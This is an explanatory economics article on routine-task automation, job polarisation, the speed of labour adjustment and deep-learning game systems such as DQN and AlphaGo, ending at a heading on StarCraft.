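# Routine work, automation and the speed of labour adjustment

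## What are routine tasks, and what does the claim about speed say?

Automation means having machines do work that people did before, and economists have argued about its effect on employment since the first factories. Most of them came to accept that machines destroy some jobs, create others and leave people richer on the whole. But some still worried that machines might take over work faster than people can find something else to do. The best-known statement of this worry is in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), an essay by the British economist John Maynard Keynes, which he first gave as lectures in 1928 and revised as the Great Depression set in. He warned of what he called a new disease, "technological unemployment", which occurs when we discover ways to save labour at a rate "outrunning the pace at which we can find new uses for labour".

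Keynes's evidence for the faster of the two rates in his definition was that American factory output per head had risen 40 per cent between 1919 and 1925, and he expected similar gains in farming. Within his readers' lifetimes, he thought, agriculture, mining and manufacturing might need only a quarter of the human effort they had been using. He still called the unemployment "a temporary phase of maladjustment" and predicted living standards four to eight times higher in a hundred years. He did not estimate how long this phase would last, and much of the later argument is about its length.

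The idea predates Keynes's term for it, "technological unemployment". Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, trace it to James Steuart, who wrote in 1767 that machinery would normally put people out of work only if it was introduced very suddenly, and then only temporarily. They also cite the American labour economist Ewan Clague, who argued in 1935 that industry was displacing workers faster than it could reabsorb them, and that "age and death" would eventually remove the surplus of older workers. On their reading of the record, forecasts of mass technological unemployment were mostly wrong.

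The claim about speed does not depend on the "lump of labour" fallacy, the belief that there is only a fixed amount of work to do, so that whatever a machine does is lost to people. Economists commonly accuse people who fear machines of this fallacy, and Autor (2015), in *Paradox of Abundance*, calls the belief demonstrably false. Someone can accept that new work always appears and still say that it appears too late, or in the wrong place, for the people who lost the old work.

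### Tasks, jobs and rules

A task is a unit of work that produces output, and a job is a bundle of tasks. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) gives the example of making a shirt, which requires a person or machine to design it, spin the yarn, weave, dye, keep the accounts, arrange transport and sell the result. Machines take over tasks, but only sometimes whole jobs. A lorry driver whose vehicle steers itself may still have to check loads and deal with customers.

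The usual way of sorting tasks comes from *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003), which tried to explain why computers seemed to raise demand for educated workers. It calls a task routine if machines can accomplish it by following explicit programmed rules. An early example is the Jacquard loom of 1801, a forerunner of the computer that wove patterns from instructions on punched cards. A non-routine task is one whose rules people do not understand well enough to program. The paper cites the philosopher Michael Polanyi's observation that "we can know more than we can tell". Most adults can drive through city traffic or read a scrawled cheque, but hardly any could explain how they do it.

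Each kind of task can be mainly mental or mainly physical, which gives four boxes. The examples are from Autor and colleagues:

| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service such as a bank teller's | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, forming and testing hypotheses, selling, managing people |
| Manual | Picking and sorting, repetitive assembly | Truck driving, cleaning buildings |

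Autor, Levy and Murnane predicted that computers would replace people on a large scale in routine tasks, make people more productive in non-routine cognitive tasks, and have little effect of either kind on non-routine manual tasks.

A task is routine in this sense if someone can write out the steps for doing it, whether or not it is dull or badly paid. Cleaning offices may be both, but it is non-routine because nobody can write out what to do in every cluttered room. Bookkeeping takes schooling, yet much of it is routine. Because routine work is not the same as low-paid work, economists connect its automation with job polarisation, in which high-paid and low-paid jobs grow while middle-paid jobs decline.

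Autor and colleagues noted that engineers can often automate a manual task that seems to need eyes and judgement if they control its surroundings tightly enough, as on an assembly line where every windscreen arrives in the same position. Their classification also reflected the technology of the time. They wrote that non-routine cognitive tasks do not "(yet)" lend themselves to computerisation, and mentioned in a footnote that pattern-recognition software, including neural networks, was under development but had so far played little part.

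Deep learning trains large neural networks on examples, so a programmer no longer has to state the rules, and a machine can learn a task that nobody can describe. Under the 2003 definition, driving is still non-routine even when a car drives itself, because people still cannot write down the rules. But the automation frontier has moved. The frontier is the set of tasks that machines can do at acceptable quality at a given date, whether or not anyone uses them for it. As long as it roughly matched the tasks classed as routine, "non-routine" could also be used to mean "safe from machines". That use fails once machines can do non-routine tasks as well.

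### Three speeds

The question "how fast is automation going?" has at least three answers, depending on what one is timing.

- Capability: how quickly the automation frontier expands.
- Adoption: how quickly employers actually put the technology to use, which happens after the capability exists and sometimes long after.
- Labour adjustment: how quickly employment adapts to the lost tasks, through less hiring, retirement, job changes, retraining, moving house and new kinds of work.

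Capability, adoption and labour adjustment could each move at a different speed. In the case of robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with no driver on board, the capability exists once a car can handle a city's traffic alone. Adoption then depends on permits, the cost of vehicles and how many cities the company opens in. Adjustment depends on whether young people stop becoming taxi drivers, whether older drivers retire, and what the drivers in between can earn elsewhere.

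Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the development and adoption of a technology into three stages. Invention produces methods and capabilities, such as large language models. Innovation turns them into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Diffusion covers early use and then people's slower adaptation to the product. He warns that evaluating a model does not show whether products built on it are useful. In an essay that appeared in Chinese as Huxiu's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu uses dictation software to illustrate how wide the gap between capability and usefulness can be. Dragon NaturallySpeaking reached 95 per cent accuracy in 1997, but consumers got almost nothing from it over the next two decades because of company takeovers, a poor choice of market and compatibility problems.

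Confusing the speeds of capability, adoption and adjustment leads to bad inferences in both directions. Commentators often report a striking test result as news about jobs, though it measures capability. People also take a year without mass layoffs as proof that machines cannot do the work, when the reason may be slow adoption or smooth adjustment. Exposure scores can be misread in the same way, because they measure how much of an occupation's work a technology could do or speed up. That is a measure of capability, not a forecast of job loss.

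An occupation can shrink through attrition, which means workers leaving it by retirement or by choice. If 4 per cent of its workers leave every year and employers replace none of them, the occupation shrinks by 4 per cent a year without any dismissals. Newcomers who would have taken those jobs are worse off, but layoff figures do not count them.

### What automation does to the demand for labour

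Acemoglu and Restrepo distinguish three effects on demand for labour once employers adopt a machine. The displacement effect is the fall in demand when machines take over tasks that people did. The productivity effect raises demand for people in the remaining tasks, because cheaper output leads to more production. The reinstatement effect is the rise in demand when new tasks appear in which people do better than machines. Such tasks gave work to machinists, conductors and managers in the nineteenth century, and to programmers and database designers in the computer age.

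The effect of automation on labour demand depends on the balance between displacement and productivity. What employers pay for labour equals the value they add multiplied by labour's share of it. Suppose an industry adds £100 million of value and pays £60 million of that to its workers. If machines then take over enough tasks to cut labour's share from 60 to 40 per cent, the industry must grow to £150 million before its wage bill returns to £60 million. It may well grow that much if the machines are a great improvement, but it will not if they are only slightly better than workers who were already cheap. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore think a mediocre machine can reduce labour demand more than an excellent one.

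Acemoglu and Restrepo (2016), in *The race between machines and humans*, credit reinstatement, the creation of new tasks for labour, with keeping labour's place through earlier waves of automation. The economist Wassily Leontief feared that workers would be displaced as horses were by the engine. Acemoglu and Restrepo reply that people, unlike horses, have an advantage in new and more complex activities. They also argue that a burst of automation tends to correct itself, because it lowers what firms pay for labour and so makes it more profitable to invent tasks that use labour. This correction fails if inventing ways to automate has become permanently easier than inventing new tasks.

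Automation's effects on employment need not arrive together. A firm can stop needing a clerk in the month it installs the software, but the extra demand from cheaper output takes longer to build, and the occupation that will eventually employ the clerk, or the clerk's children, may not exist yet. The claim about speed concerns this delay between the loss of old jobs and the growth of new ones.

### The claim as an argument

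Put as premises and a conclusion, the modern version runs like this:

1. The automation frontier is accelerating, and it now takes in non-routine tasks.
2. Adoption follows capability closely.
3. Labour adjustment has a limited speed, which people and institutions cannot raise much at short notice.
4. So employers will shed labour from old tasks faster than workers can move to other work, and unemployment, or a long spell of lower earnings, will follow.

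The first premise is a little stronger than the argument needs, since a steady pace would suffice if it were fast enough. With acceleration, any fixed limit on adjustment is eventually exceeded, as long as adoption keeps up and there are still tasks left to automate. The second premise is brief, but the argument depends on it, because without it even a rapidly advancing frontier would displace nobody.

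The frontier, adoption and adjustment each require different evidence. For the frontier, one would want repeated measurements of the same kinds of real work over several years, with quality judged by a paying customer's standard. A single success on a non-routine task shows that the old boundary no longer holds, but it is little evidence of pace. For adoption, the evidence is in business surveys, records of use, and the number of years between a machine's first competent performance and its ordinary use. The premise would be in doubt if those delays turned out as long for AI as for electricity. For adjustment, the best evidence is how soon displaced workers found jobs, at what pay, and how fast whole occupations have shrunk in the past without leaving their members unable to find other work. Determining how fast is too fast requires formal models, which need data on all three.

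The claim about speed is often made alongside a stronger one, that there will eventually be too little work left for people. The economist Daniel Susskind distinguishes the two in his 2020 book *A World Without Work*. In frictional technological unemployment, work exists but people cannot take it up because they lack the skills, live elsewhere or feel that it does not suit their identity. In structural technological unemployment, there is not enough work for everyone. The claim about speed concerns the frictional kind. Susskind expects frictional unemployment first and structural unemployment later, as machines gradually take over more tasks.

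### Who holds which position

Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, then both at MIT, framed the current debate in a 2011 book. Autor reports that they argued people were in danger of losing the "race against the machine" because technology was advancing faster than skills and organisations.

Leaders of AI companies have since given timelines. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent within one to five years. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft said in February 2026 that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. These forecasts depend heavily on the second premise. Both men's companies sell the technology, which is a reason for caution, although it also lets them see the most advanced systems early.

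Sceptics dispute different parts of the argument. David Autor, the MIT economist who co-wrote the 2003 paper, argues in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015) that commentators overstate how far machines replace people and neglect how far they make people more productive. But in *Paradox of Abundance* he worried about a growing surplus of less-educated labour in rich countries, and thought that young people giving up on work for lack of demand might amount to technological unemployment. He also cited a 2014 poll of leading economists in which 88 per cent agreed that automation had not historically reduced American employment, while 43 per cent thought that information technology and automation were a central reason for stagnant median wages.

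Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who won the Nobel prize in 2025, bases his view on the historical record. He and his co-authors call the painful shift out of cottage industry "by and large a one-generation affair", after which new sectors employed the weavers' children. This can be read as reassurance or as a concession, since a generation is the whole working life of the people affected. By November 2026, on Chicago Booth Review's podcast *Capitalisn't*, he worried more about the political and social institutions around AI than about the technology, and wanted innovation to go faster.

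Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the second premise in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed economies without behaving like a separate species, and argue that AI has to pass through the same slow stages of product development and diffusion.

A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) attributes the differences between forecasts to a few unknowns, including how fast AI progresses, how fast it spreads, and how well firms and workers can adapt. It sorts people in the debate into camps by when they expect AI to do many work tasks reliably and how strong and quick they expect job creation to be. It places Amodei, Suleyman, OpenAI's Sam Altman and the economist Anton Korinek among "the alarmed", Narayanan, Kapoor and Acemoglu among "the patient", and Autor, with an asterisk, among "the excited".

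In practice, the camps are less clearly divided. In July 2026 Brynjolfsson, Korinek and two colleagues organised a short declaration, which Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced with more than 200 signatures, sixteen of them from Nobel laureates. According to the text, which Axios (2026) printed in full, AI could bring a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution in a vastly shorter time, with large-scale job displacement among the risks. Korinek put the speed claim most plainly, saying that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, and "AI may give us only a few years". Brynjolfsson commented instead on the gap between AI's capabilities and economists' understanding of them.

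The signatories included executives such as OpenAI's finance chief Sarah Friar, according to The Express Tribune's *Nobel laureates among more than 200 experts urging action* (2026). The co-directors of the MIT Stone Center (2026), including Autor, also signed. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution objected that policymakers would be steering before they had any idea what they were doing. He was criticising the remedy and did not dispute the forecast. Acemoglu signed because he wants developers to redirect AI towards complementing workers. That same month he published an essay, carried in Chinese by Huxiu, in which he expects AI to be able to fully replace less than 5 per cent of work over the next ten years.

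## What has automation done to routine jobs since the 1970s?

Employers have been shifting routine tasks to computers for about half a century, so routine jobs offer the longest modern record of how workers fare when machines take over a whole class of work. By one estimate, the real price of computing power has fallen more than a trillionfold, and Autor and colleagues built their 2003 model around that decline.

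### The model, step by step

The model has one equation:

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

Q is output, R is labour in routine tasks, C is computer capital and N is labour in non-routine tasks. β, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of non-routine work in production. R and C are added inside the bracket, so computer capital can replace routine labour one for one. Routine and non-routine inputs are multiplied together, so having more of one makes the other more productive. For instance, a lawyer does better research with a thorough search of the literature. Firms can buy any amount of computer capital at a price ρ, which keeps falling.

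1. No employer will pay a routine worker more than it costs to have a computer do the same work. The routine wage therefore equals ρ and falls with it.
2. Because routine input is now cheaper, firms use more of it for each unit of non-routine labour. A 1 per cent fall in ρ raises that ratio by about 1/β per cent.
3. Non-routine workers have more routine input to work with, so they produce more and their wage rises.
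4. Workers compare what they could earn in each kind of task, and some routine workers switch.

Firms end up using more routine input than before but less routine labour, and computers more than fill the gap.

Suppose β is one half and there are 100 workers. Each can do one unit of routine work an hour. In that hour, 60 of them could instead do a full unit of non-routine work, 30 could do half a unit and 10 could do a tenth. The price of computer capital, ρ, starts at 0.50 and halves to 0.25. The non-routine wage per unit is then 1/(4ρ), so it doubles from 0.50 to 1.00.

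| Workers | Non-routine units per hour | Hourly pay before | Hourly pay after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 0.50 (non-routine) | 1.00 (non-routine) |
| 30 | 0.5 | 0.50 (routine) | 0.50 (non-routine) |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.50 (routine) | 0.25 (routine) |

Output rises from 60 to 150. The first group's pay doubles, the second group changes occupation and earns the same as before, and the third group loses half its pay. If the 30 workers in the second group could not switch occupations, they would also lose half their pay.

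Nobody is unemployed in this model, because people switch at once and at no cost. It can therefore show who gains and loses from cheaper computers, but not how long the switch takes. It also treats the boundary between routine and non-routine tasks as fixed, but deep learning later shifted it.

### Testing it on job descriptions

Censuses do not record what people do at work, so Autor and colleagues tested the model using the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, a US government handbook for job placement. Its examiners had visited workplaces and scored more than 12,000 occupations on 44 scales, from training time to physical demands. Autor and colleagues picked five of these scales, including finger dexterity to represent routine manual work and mathematical reasoning to represent non-routine analytical work. They matched the scores to US census and survey data on who held which job from 1960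 to 1998, and expressed them as centiles of the 1960 distribution, so that the 1960 average is 50.

Autor and Price (2013), in *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market*, rebuilt these series with revised occupation codes and extended them to 2009:

| Task | 1960 | 1970 | 1980 | 2000 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine cognitive | 50.0 | 53.2 | 51.2 | 42.6 | 39.5 |
| Routine manual | 50.0 | 55.3 | 54.9 | 47.6 | 45.2 |
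| Non-routine analytical | 50.0 | 51.5 | 57.5 | 64.2 | 63.9 |
| Non-routine interpersonal | 50.0 | 49.9 | 57.9 | 66.4 | 66.7 |
| Non-routine manual | 50.0 | 47.0 | 45.2 | 42.5 | 43.1 |

Routine work was still growing in the 1960s, and most of its decline came after 1980. The change was gradual, with routine cognitive work losing about 12 centiles in 29 years. Centiles are ranks, so they do not translate directly into numbers of jobs.

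To test whether computers caused the trend, Autor and colleagues compared industries. Those that relied most on routine tasks in 1960 went on to adopt more computers. An industry with a routine share 10 percentage points higher in 1960 had about 13 points more of its workforce using a computer on the job by 1997. Routine share explained only a tenth of the variation in computer use between industries, so many other factors mattered too. Industries that computerised faster also cut routine labour faster in the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s, but not in the 1960s, before most of them had computers. This is probably the best evidence in the paper, because a long-running trend unrelated to computers should have shown up in the 1960s too.

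The shift also happened among people with the same schooling. Computerisation accounted for essentially all of the movement out of routine tasks among high-school graduates and people with some college. The link was weaker for people who had not finished high school, and Autor and colleagues suggested that these workers might have too few skills for employers to move them to other tasks.

Some of the change took place within occupations, so it does not show up in counts of how many people work in each one. In 1976 the government's careers handbook described secretaries as relieving their employers of routine duties, mostly by typing, taking shorthand and dealing with callers. By 2000 it described them as training new staff and doing research on the internet.

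Autor and colleagues' best-known estimate is that their model can explain 60 per cent of the rise in relative demand for college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. This estimate is uncertain and depends on the period and on which task changes are counted. Counting only movements between occupations, task changes linked to computers explain 20 to 25 per cent of the rise over those years. When changes within occupations are also counted, the share is 60 to 90 per cent for the last two decades of the period. A 2001 draft put the total at 30 to 40 per cent. Autor and colleagues regarded the calculation as illustrative, partly because it treats the arrival of computers as external to firms, when in practice a firm decides on its computers and its jobs together.

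Autor and Price also found that after 2000 routine work kept shrinking, but non-routine analytical and interpersonal work stopped growing. Under the model, demand for this non-routine work should have kept rising because computers were still getting cheaper. They called this a puzzle and did not resolve it.

Their breakdown by sex shows that the decline in routine work extended beyond the factory. Women's routine cognitive score fell by about 20 centiles between 1980 and 2009, and men's by about 7. Women's interpersonal score rose from 42.7 to 61.9 over the same period. The group that left routine work fastest also moved up into interpersonal work fastest, but these figures compare successive workforces, and many of the women in the later figures had never been typists.

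### The shrinking middle

Routine jobs such as bookkeeping and machine operation tended to pay middling wages, so their decline reduced the share of jobs in the middle of the pay scale. *The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs and the Polarization of the US Labor Market* (2013), by David Autor and David Dorn, is the standard account for the United States. It compares local labour markets between 1980 and 2005. Places that had specialised in routine work adopted information technology faster, and more of their less-educated workers moved into service jobs such as cleaning, catering and personal care. Earnings in these places grew most at the top and bottom of the pay scale.

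Goos, Manning and Salomons (2014), in *Explaining job polarization*, found the same pattern of employment change across 16 Western European countries between 1993 and 2010. They gave each occupation a routine score, which rises with its routine tasks and falls with its abstract and manual ones, and scored how easily employers could move the work abroad. The two scores are correlated at 0.46, because tasks simple enough to write down for a computer are often simple enough to write down for a contractor in another country. This makes the effects of automation and offshoring hard to separate. In a 2011 draft, Goos and colleagues concluded that routine automation was the most important factor and that offshoring also played a role. They found that shifts in demand between products partly offset these effects.

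The OECD's *What is happening to middle-skill workers?* reports that across the organisation's mostly rich member countries, middle-skill occupations' share of total employment fell by over 11 percentage points between the mid-1990s and 2016–18, while the high-skill share rose by 9. The low-skill share therefore rose by only about 2 points.

Some researchers doubt that low-paid employment grew. A column on the economics site VoxEU ranked occupations in Germany, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom by earnings and divided them into fifths. The best-paid fifth grew from 20 per cent of employment in the early 1990s to about 30 per cent in 2015. The worst-paid fifth shrank by 3 to 5 percentage points in every country except the UK. On this evidence, employment polarised only in the UK and upgraded in the other three countries. The column attributes the disagreement partly to which workers studies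 leave out. Many low-paid farm jobs disappeared in these years, so a study that omits farming misses much of the decline in low-paid work.

The European polarisation study by Goos and colleagues omitted farming, teaching and public administration. They report in their appendix that the results are qualitatively the same when these groups are included.

The estimates also depend on how occupations are coded. When Autor and Price applied the revised codes, the 1980 score for interpersonal work rose from 53.3 in the original paper to 57.9, a difference as large as some of the changes over a whole decade. The routine cognitive score for 1980 barely changed, from 51.8 to 51.2. The decline of routine work is therefore a robust finding, while claims about which jobs grew in its place depend more on the measure used.

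### Slow decline or sudden losses?

Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu argue in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (2020) that essentially all of the loss of routine employment in the United States happened during economic downturns, and that the jobs did not come back afterwards. They use this to explain the jobless recoveries after the recessions of 1990–91, 2001 and 2007–09, when output recovered but employment lagged far behind. Employment in non-routine occupations recovered much as it had after earlier recessions. Sudden losses are much harder to absorb than a steady decline, which can happen mostly through retirements.

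One plausible reason is that reorganising a firm costs least when business is slack, so managers put it off in good years. If so, the average pace of job loss over a decade is a poor guide to the pace in its worst year. A labour market that could absorb losses at the average pace might still be unable to absorb them in a recession.

European data look different. Goos and colleagues plotted employment year by year to see whether recessions explained their result, and found mostly steady trends. But they averaged over many countries, which do not all enter recession in the same year, so their plots would hide some of the bunching around recessions. Labour law may also matter, since many European countries make layoffs slower and costlier than the United States does.

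### Where would-be routine workers went

*Disappearing Routine Jobs* (Matias Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu, 2017) examines which Americans stopped doing routine work. Routine work declined mainly because people in certain groups became less likely to do it, and a few groups accounted for most of that change. *The Individual-Level Patterns Underlying the Decline of Routine Jobs* (Cortes, 2019) describes these groups as men with low levels of education and women with intermediate levels. They also account for a substantial part of the growth in low-paid manual service work and in the number of people without a job.

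In the 2003 model, everyone who leaves a routine task takes up a non-routine one, but in the data some people stopped working and many others took the worse-paid kind of non-routine job. The three economists also tested whether automation alone could produce changes of this size in a standard model of the labour market. They found that it could not, so something else must have contributed. Their result therefore describes who lost out, but is weaker evidence on why.

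Cortes also followed individual men over time. Those who stayed in routine jobs had significantly slower long-run wage growth than those who switched, including those who moved to lower-skilled manual work. This fits the model, in which the price of routine work keeps falling and workers who stay in it gradually lose money. But men choose whether to switch, and those who left may have had more options to begin with, so the comparison doesn't show that any given bookkeeper would have gained by becoming a caretaker.

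### Industrial robots

Industrial robots are a narrower technology than computers, and economists can count them. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated each American local labour market's exposure to robots from its mix of industries and the spread of robots in each industry. A town that built cars was far more exposed than one that processed insurance claims. They then compared changes in employment and pay across these markets.

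In the published version, *Robots and Jobs* (2020), one more robot per thousand workers lowers the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent. If 60 in every 100 people work, a thousand workers belong to a population of about 1,670, so the estimate comes to a little over three jobs lost per robot. The most exposed areas had not followed a different trend before 1990, which counts against the idea that robots went to places already in decline. Exposure to robots was also only weakly related to Chinese and Mexican imports, offshoring and the decline of routine jobs, so the estimate does not merely reflect one of those.

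A summary from MIT Sloan puts the number of US jobs lost to robots at about 400,000, a small share of the roughly 150 million jobs in the economy. Effects were larger in the areas that installed the robots, which matters for adjustment because new jobs in Texas do little to help a welder in Michigan.

Germany has far more robots per worker than the United States, but robots did not reduce its total employment. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), Wolfgang Dauth, Sebastian Findeisen, Jens Südekum and Nicole Woessner used administrative records of German workers and found that robots reduced manufacturing employment there too, but new service jobs fully offset the loss. Workers already in the exposed plants became, if anything, more likely to stay with their employer, often in new tasks. The decline in manufacturing jobs mostly affected young people entering the labour market,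 who found fewer openings. Some of them responded by choosing university over vocational training.

The German labour market adjusted to robots mainly through attrition and reduced hiring. This spares existing workers who would find it hardest to start again and shifts the burden to young people, who have the most time to choose other work. If employers want to cut jobs faster than workers leave, however, they have to dismiss people or keep them on with too little to do. Robots did not reduce the need for workers that quickly in Germany.

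### Does the theory fit wages?

The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington research group with ties to the labour movement, rejects polarisation as an explanation for American pay. Its researchers point out that middle-wage occupations have been shrinking and higher-wage ones expanding since the 1950s, while wage trends have varied considerably. Low-wage occupations grew in importance in the 2000s but stayed below 15 per cent of employment throughout. The researchers conclude that no existing account based on technology adequately explains three decades of wages.

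The first half of this objection is weaker than it seems. Middle-wage and routine occupations overlap but are different groups, and in the 1960s routine work was growing while middle-wage work was already shrinking. Middle-wage work can decline for different reasons in different decades.

The wage half is harder to answer. One reply is that average pay in an occupation is a poor guide to what its tasks are worth, because the people in it change. In the numerical example above, the price of non-routine work doubles, but average pay in non-routine jobs rises only from 0.50 to 0.83 because 30 less productive workers join. Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality* (2022) avoids this problem by comparing groups of workers defined by characteristics such as education, age and sex. It attributes 50 to 70 per cent of the change in the American wage structure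 over four decades to falls in the relative wages of groups that had specialised in routine tasks in fast-automating industries.

Routine occupations have often lost jobs while their pay rose, which is hard to explain with the 2003 model. David Autor and Neil Thompson argue in *Expertise* (2025) that automation's effect on employment and pay depends on whether it removes the easier or the harder tasks in a job. Computers took over the simpler work of accounting clerks, so the remaining job required more skill, paid better and employed fewer people. Inventory clerks lost the tasks that required skill, so more people could do the job, employment grew and pay fell. Autor and Thompson find this pattern across occupations over four decades. If they are right, one cannot predict from the share of tasks automated whether employment or pay will fall.

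The American job market has also changed since most of this research was done. David Deming, Christopher Ong and Lawrence Summers report in *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market* (2025) that it is no longer polarising. Employment has fallen in low-paid and middle-paid occupations and has grown only in highly paid ones. Retail sales jobs fell by a quarter in a decade, probably because of online shopping. Low-paid service work, which many people without degrees had moved into as routine jobs disappeared, has stopped growing.

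## What did the deep-learning game results show about tasks without written rules?

People who lost routine work had to look for tasks that computers could not do. Many of those tasks depend on tacit skills, which people have but cannot put into words, such as cracking an egg on the edge of a bowl or recognising a bird from a brief glimpse. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, Autor (2014) named this obstacle to programming after the philosopher Polanyi, whom he and his co-authors had quoted in 2003.

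Autor's example is a program that identifies chairs. If the programmer defines a chair as an object with legs, arms, a seat and a back, the program misses the many chairs that lack one of these. If the programmer then makes the back optional, the program starts to accept tables. A schoolchild hardly ever makes mistakes at this task but cannot explain how they recognise a chair.

Autor saw two ways around the paradox. Engineers can simplify the surroundings until the task no longer needs the tacit skill. Kiva Systems, a warehouse-robot firm that Amazon bought in 2012, did this by having robots carry whole shelves to a person, who still picked the goods by hand. Engineers can also use machine learning, in which a program works out from many labelled examples which features make an object likely to be a chair. In 2014 Autor thought the results were uneven. IBM's Watson had beaten human champions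 at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but had also answered "Toronto" to a question about US cities. He also doubted that a program could learn from pictures alone what a chair is for. Image recognition has since improved greatly, but the clearest early evidence that the paradox need not limit automation came from games.

### Atari: learning from the score

The game systems combined deep neural networks with reinforcement learning. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each point on a screen, and produces a prediction. Training adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. A "deep" network has many layers of these calculations. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a reward such as points, and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time, without being told which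 actions were correct.

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) described a system that combined deep learning and reinforcement learning to play seven video games from the Atari 2600, a home console. The researchers worked at DeepMind, a London company that Google later bought. By 2015 they had extended the system, called a deep Q-network or DQN, to 49 games. It received the pixels on the screen, the score and the list of available joystick actions, but no description of the rules.

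For each possible action, the network estimates Q, the total points it can expect from then on. After every move, training pulls the estimate towards

target = r + γ × max Q(next screen)

where r is the points the move has just earned, max Q is the network's estimate for the best action on the next screen, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant points count for less. Suppose the network rated a move left at 10 points. The move earns 1 point, the best action on the next screen has an estimate of 12, and γ is 0.99. The target is then 1 + 0.99 × 12 = 12.88, so training raises the old estimate. Over many games, information about points far in the future works its way back to the moves that led to them.

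The program also has to try things out, so it sometimes presses a button at random. It trains on moves drawn from a store of past play, because consecutive screens are nearly identical and a network that learns from them in order tends to learn badly. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), two members of the team, report in *From Pixels to Actions* that performance collapsed when they switched this replay off.

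DQN beat earlier machine-learning methods in 43 of the 49 games, and in more than half of them it reached over 75 per cent of the level of a professional games tester. On this scale, random play is zero and the tester's score is 100, so if random play scores 200 and the tester 1,000, a score of 800 counts as 75 per cent. In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, DQN learned to dig a tunnel at one side so that the ball would clear the wall from behind.

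DQN failed badly at a few games. Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, worked on two of the hardest, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, in which points come rarely. A program that explores by pressing random buttons may never reach the first reward, and then it has nothing to learn from. Hosu and Rebedea got much better results by starting practice from positions that human players had reached, using human skill to make up for the scarce rewards.

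In 2020, a system called Agent57 also beat the human benchmark on the hardest games. Google DeepMind (2020) listed four on which every earlier system of this type had failed, including *Montezuma's Revenge*. Seven years had passed between the first competent Atari play and success on the last of the hard games, in a domain where experiments cost almost nothing.

DeepMind used the same DQN design and training method for every game, but had to train a new network for each. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on one game could not play another well.

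### Go, with and without human games

Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. Strong players often choose a move because it looks right, without being able to fully justify it, which makes Go a good test of tacit skill. The game also has too many possible sequences of moves for a computer to search them all. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) estimates roughly 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game, which gives about 250^150 possible sequences, a number with some 360 digits.

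AlphaGo's developers first trained a network to predict the moves of expert Go players, using 30 million positions from an online server. It predicted the expert's move 57 per cent of the time, against 44 per cent for the best earlier work. They then had a copy of this network play older versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The improved copy won more than 80 per cent of its games against the original. Finally, they trained a second network to judge who was winning. When they trained it on human games, it memorised the results, so they trained it instead on 30 million positions from self-play, each from a different game.

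During a match AlphaGo looked ahead by exploring the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Q measures how well the move has turned out in the lookahead so far, P is the probability the first network gives it, and N is how often the search has already tried it. The search therefore begins with moves that look natural to human experts, then shifts towards whichever moves turn out well in the lookahead.

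AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to nil. This was the first computer win against a professional on a full-sized board, which observers had thought was at least a decade away. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, four games to one.

AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game became famous. Hassabis (2026) writes in *From games to biology and beyond* that commentators first thought it was a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it.

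In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, without any human games. They gave it only the rules and started it from random play. One network suggested moves and predicted the winner. Lookahead chose better moves than the network alone, so the researchers trained the network to match those choices and to predict the eventual result. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

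A later run lasted 40 days, and DeepMind rated the programs against each other on the Elo scale, on which a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four:

| Program | Learned from human games? | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network without lookahead | No | 3,055 |
| Version that beat Fan Hui | Yes | 3,144 |
| Version that beat Lee Sedol | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | Yes | 4,858 |
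| AlphaGo Zero | No | 5,185 |

The program in the first row of the table comes closest to intuition, since it plays the move that looks best without looking ahead. It was nearly as strong as the version that beat Fan Hui, and adding lookahead raised its rating by more than 2,000 points.

### StarCraft: a game with hidden information

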